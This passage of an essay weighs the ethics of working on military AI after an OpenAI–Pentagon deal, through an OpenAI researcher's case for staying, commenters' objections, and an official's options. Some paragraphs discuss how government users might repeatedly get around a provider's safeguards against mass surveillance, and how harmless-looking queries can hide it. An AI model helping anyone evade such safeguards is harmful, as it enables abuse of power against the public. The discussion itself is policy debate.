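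The replies to Nick's post were more useful to someone considering such a job. One commenter quoted a 2015 list of harmful jobs from 80,000 Hours, which ranked weapons research sixth. The charity had argued that new weapons usually spread to both sides and make wars more destructive. Another commenter, Dicentra, defended working at OpenAI but not the company itself. Dicentra thought OpenAI had a good chance of creating a superintelligence, so it needed a good safety team even if nobody trusted its leaders.

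Nick Laing replied that he had never seen an organisation make that argument officially. If this was the real reason to work there, he wanted 80,000 Hours to tell readers so and to warn them about the downsides. He thought employees would need strong moral resistance to what they heard at work, or they might forget why they had joined. They would also find it draining to hide some of their intentions from colleagues. Alex Parry added that most machine-learning engineers lacked the resilience and social skills for this.

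Parry was generalising about a large group of people, but Laing's warnings would be useful in any review of defense jobs. Hiding intentions would be a particularly bad plan for someone with a clearance, because the job depends on trust and investigators expect complete honesty. An applicant who couldn't tell her future boss that she worries about losing control of AI should probably apply to a different office.

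### An OpenAI researcher's case for staying

Barak, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, said he would rather AI companies focused on science, health care and education. If somebody had to work on weapons or spying, he would prefer that it not be his company. But he thought the deal gave OpenAI a chance to treat mass surveillance as it treats cyberattacks and biological weapons, by measuring the danger and building defences against it.

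His main fear is that AI will give a government a workforce that never leaks, blows the whistle or disobeys an illegal order. He imagines a tax agency that has replaced its staff with AI agents. Its leaders could order investigations of their political enemies on a huge scale. Even a well-behaved agent might not realise that someone had picked its target for political reasons, whereas a human auditor who goes home and reads the news may work it out.

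Barak thought the contract would matter less than what OpenAI's engineers did next. They could build safeguards into the system, and some would work alongside its military users. OpenAI would start with the least risky uses and for now would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He didn't think the safeguards had to be perfect, because mass surveillance requires many queries, and officials would have to get around the safeguards repeatedly without OpenAI noticing.

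Commenters doubted that OpenAI could enforce its terms. One argued that the Pentagon would exploit any ambiguity in the contract, and quoted Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, as saying that contractors usually can't terminate a contract even if the government breaches it. The commenter also thought that the Pentagon could legally try to defeat the safeguards if the contract didn't forbid it, and that OpenAI might never find out if it kept no record of the queries. Barak replied that the dispute was very unlikely to reach a court, and that a court case would at least expose the surveillance.

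What seems the strongest objection came from another commenter, who argued that mass surveillance can look exactly like ordinary data analysis, because each query is harmless and only the overall pattern is alarming. The commenter thought it would be a stretch to give OpenAI even a 50% chance of preventing legal domestic mass surveillance if the Pentagon acted in bad faith. Barak accepted that OpenAI would need different methods from the ones it used against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but thought it could follow the same general process of testing and adding safeguards. That process depends on recognising misuse, which the commenter thought might be impossible.

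A third commenter thought people who align AI with its owners' wishes should quit. The commenter argued that companies respond to new safety techniques by moving faster, and that powerful people gain more power from AI that reliably obeys them. Barak's reasons for staying don't overcome this objection, because safeguards that OpenAI controls leave OpenAI with a great deal of power.

### The same choices for an official

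Suppose a Pentagon official is told to plan a surveillance programme she thinks is wrong. She could refuse, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic refused in public, and much of the effect probably came from the publicity. If she refuses a classified assignment, her boss can give it to someone else and nobody outside will hear about it. The programme will probably go ahead unless she has rare skills or several colleagues refuse with her. Not wanting to take part may still be a good enough reason to refuse.

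Barak's argument for staying is stronger for a government official than for Barak himself. An OpenAI engineer might see thousands of queries that look like routine analysis, while an official in the office that sends them may know their purpose. She can also read the news and notice that everyone on a list belongs to the president's opposition. This helps only if she can act on it. If she can report it only to the person who ordered the work, her presence may do little except make the programme look better supervised than it is.

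The argument for quitting matters for testers, whose work makes military AI more reliable. An applicant who mainly fears accidents should want that reliability, but for one who mainly fears that the government will abuse its power, a surveillance tool that works perfectly may be worse than one that keeps failing. The second applicant might prefer to work for an inspector general or a congressional committee, limiting what officials can do with the tool rather than improving it.

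Once she is in the job, she could borrow the job-board manager's idea of deciding in advance what would change her mind. For example, she might decide to look for another job if none of her warnings delays or changes a system within a year. A year without changes could also mean that the systems were good, so she would need to count the warnings she gave as well as the changes that followed.

Resigning in protest is also harder for an official than for the robotics manager, who could name the deal she objected to because it was already public. An official could do the same over a public policy, but over a secret programme she could say little more than that she disagreed with her department. She would also lose access to the evidence on the day she left, so if she wants an inspector general or an intelligence committee to investigate, she should normally go to them before she resigns.
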